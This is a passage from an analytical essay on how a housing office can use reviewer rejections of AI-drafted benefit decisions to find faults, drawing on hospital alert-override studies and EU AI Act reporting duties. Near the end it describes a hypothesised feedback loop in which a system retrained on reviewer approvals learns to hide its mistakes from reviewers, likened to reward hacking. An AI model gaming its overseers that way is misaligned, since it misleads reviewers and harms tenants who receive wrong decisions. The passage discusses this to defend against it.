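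*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) screened about 1,500 different alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023, excluding the standard warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest.

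The worst of these alerts warned staff that nobody had verified which medicines a patient took before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 299,523 times. A panel of more than 30 specialists explained that pharmacists and doctors shared the job of checking the medicines, and the alert appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Clinicians were right to dismiss it, but the hospital still needed someone to verify the medicines.

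Eight of the 11 alerts had been failing at a steady rate, like the overtime mistake. Overrides of the other three rose sharply. One of these warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Al Wahsh and colleagues learned from clinical staff that Mayo had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, and that nurses at that site, many of them new, thought monitoring infection control wasn't their job. The team recommended sending the alert silently to infection control administrators instead.

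An engineer who had checked only the software would have closed that case as "no fault found". The housing office could make the same mistake if it sent its 24 files to the provider without asking caseworkers what had changed for self-employed tenants.

A high override rate didn't always lead Mayo to remove an alert. Four of the eight steady alerts existed to meet regulatory requirements, and staff dismissed these 86% to 96% of the time. Al Wahsh and colleagues also found that it was unclear who on Mayo's clinical side was responsible for refining an alert after its launch, and concluded that each alert needs a continuing owner.

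Vanderbilt University Medical Center has gone further in organising the repairs. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes its Clickbusters programme, in which clinicians and technical staff follow ten steps. These include reviewing an alert's data and the clinical evidence, discussing improvements with the people affected, making the changes in a test version, and evaluating the result.

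These programmes give good evidence that override counts can help an organisation find faults it had tolerated for years. The evidence that repairing those faults helps is weaker. Al Wahsh and colleagues don't report how many overrides their recommendations prevented, and they call for research on the long-term effect on alert fatigue and patients. Hospital alerts also differ from the housing drafts because a clinician loses a few seconds dismissing a bad alert, whereas a tenant may lose her rent money if a reviewer misses a bad draft.

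### What the AI Act requires people to pass on

If the housing office were in the EU, the law would require some of this information to reach the provider. Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the deployer to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data that deployers may supply. The provider must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements.

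The duties become stricter as the danger grows. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

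Article 73 then requires the provider to report the serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action.

The Act defines a serious incident as a system failure that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. In an ordinary rejection, the reviewer stops the draft before it can do any harm, so neither Article 26(5) nor Article 73 requires the office to report each of its 39 weekly rejections.

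The 24 self-employed rejections are more likely to fall under the Article 26(5) duty to inform the provider where relevant, because they suggest a recurring fault that the provider would need to know about. But the Act doesn't specify how many rejections make a pattern relevant, and it sets no deadline for repairing an ordinary fault.

The 16 wrong decisions that went out are harder to classify. A tenant who lost support and then her home would have suffered serious harm, but lawyers could disagree about whether this was a serious incident under the Act. The argument that it was would be stronger if the fault mainly affected tenants of one nationality, because that could breach EU discrimination law. The office might also have reason to think the system presented a risk to fundamental rights, and it would then have to suspend use. The Act refers to suspending the system, so it isn't clear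 whether holding only the self-employed drafts would be enough.

Since the start date for the listed high-risk uses is now December 2027, offices have time to settle these points by contract. An office could require its provider to acknowledge a reported pattern within two working days, tell the office about similar reports from other customers, and supply a repair or workaround by a fixed date. Hearing about other customers' reports could be especially useful to a small office. If 20 offices each saw four extra rejections of the same kind, they might all miss the pattern, but the provider would have 80 cases.

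### When rejections mislead

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and the share of overrides that researchers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. A high override rate could therefore mean that the alerts were poor in one hospital and that clinicians were ignoring good advice in another.

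Reviewers can also err mostly in one direction. The FDIC text warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. If managers judge a housing reviewer by spending, the reviewer might reject many drafts that grant support and few that stop it. Those rejections would lead the system owner to look for faults that cost the office money and overlook those that cost tenants money.

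This objection defeats any rule that changes the software automatically when rejections pass a limit, but it is much weaker against a rule that starts an inquiry. If the two caseworkers decide that only 12 of the 24 self-employed rejections were right, the office learns that the reviewer needs help with self-employed accounts. It also learns that, at a 60% catch rate, about 20 drafts were wrong and about eight of those went out.

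A second difficulty is that people change their behaviour when they are judged by a number. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. If the head of payments had to keep rejections below 57, the easiest way would be to discourage reviewers from making them. A provider whose contract penalised high rejection rates might dispute every reason code. Splitting "self-employed income" into four codes would keep each one under its limit without helping any tenants.

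The office can reduce this temptation by judging the system owner on how quickly and thoroughly they respond to alarms, rather than on how few alarms there are. An analyst outside the payments team should set the groups and limits. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data in appraisals. Reviewers who expect this have a reason to keep their number of rejections looking normal. The office could give the system owner figures by reason code, and show figures by reviewer only to the person diagnosing a fault.

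The most serious problem arises if the provider retrains the system on the reviewer's decisions, using "approved" and "rejected" as labels, because some of those labels would be wrong. In the week of the self-employed fault, the reviewer approved 16 of the 40 wrong drafts, so two in five examples of the wrong treatment of self-employed income would be labelled "approved". Even in a normal week, nine of the 39 rejected drafts are correct.

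The errors in these labels are also systematic, because the reviewer is more likely to approve a wrong draft if the mistake is hard to see. A system that learns from approvals could therefore learn to write drafts in which mistakes are hard to see, perhaps by confidently stating one total where an earlier version listed takings and expenses separately. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this feedback loop, which is untested, and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

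If it did happen, rejections would fall from 39 to 30 and then to 20, which would look like an improvement on the rejection chart, while wrong decisions reached at least as many tenants as before. The provider should therefore train on answers that caseworkers have established from the original documents. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want organisations to audit approvals against independent measures before using them in training. They also propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. The housing office could compare a sample of drafts from before and after each retraining to check whether they still include the figures a reviewer needs.

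### Evidence that the feedback works

If rejections in self-employed cases fell from 24 back to three, that would not prove that the provider had fixed the fault. The reviewer might have grown tired of rejecting these drafts, or the restriction might have kept them out of the queue. The office needs to know how many of the system's drafts are wrong when the system produces them, before any review.

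The office could save a random sample of 50 drafts for self-employed cases from before the repair and 50 from after it, and have caseworkers decide the same cases from the documents. About half the drafts were wrong during the fault, so the first sample should contain about 25 errors. If the system has returned to normal, the second should contain about three. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the office wouldn't have to rely on the reviewer's catch rate.

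For every alarm, the office should also log when the group crossed its limit, when the owner restricted the drafts, what the cause was, when the repair passed its test, and how many past decisions the office corrected. Long gaps between the dates would show where the process stalls. If caseworkers usually find the cause in three days but the provider takes three months to repair it, a better contract with the provider would help more than a better chart. If the same reason code crosses its limit again after each repair, the repairs are probably not fixing the underlying cause.

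These records still couldn't show whether the process had helped tenants, because software also improves for other reasons. Several offices that use the same system could test this by starting the process in different months, in random order. Researchers would recheck a sample of final decisions from every office and compare how many were wrong in offices that had started the process and in those still waiting.

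In such a trial, if an office that had already started reported a fault and the provider repaired it, the offices still waiting would receive the repair too. The comparison would therefore understate the value of reporting faults to the provider, though it could still measure what each office does for itself, such as restricting drafts early and correcting past decisions.
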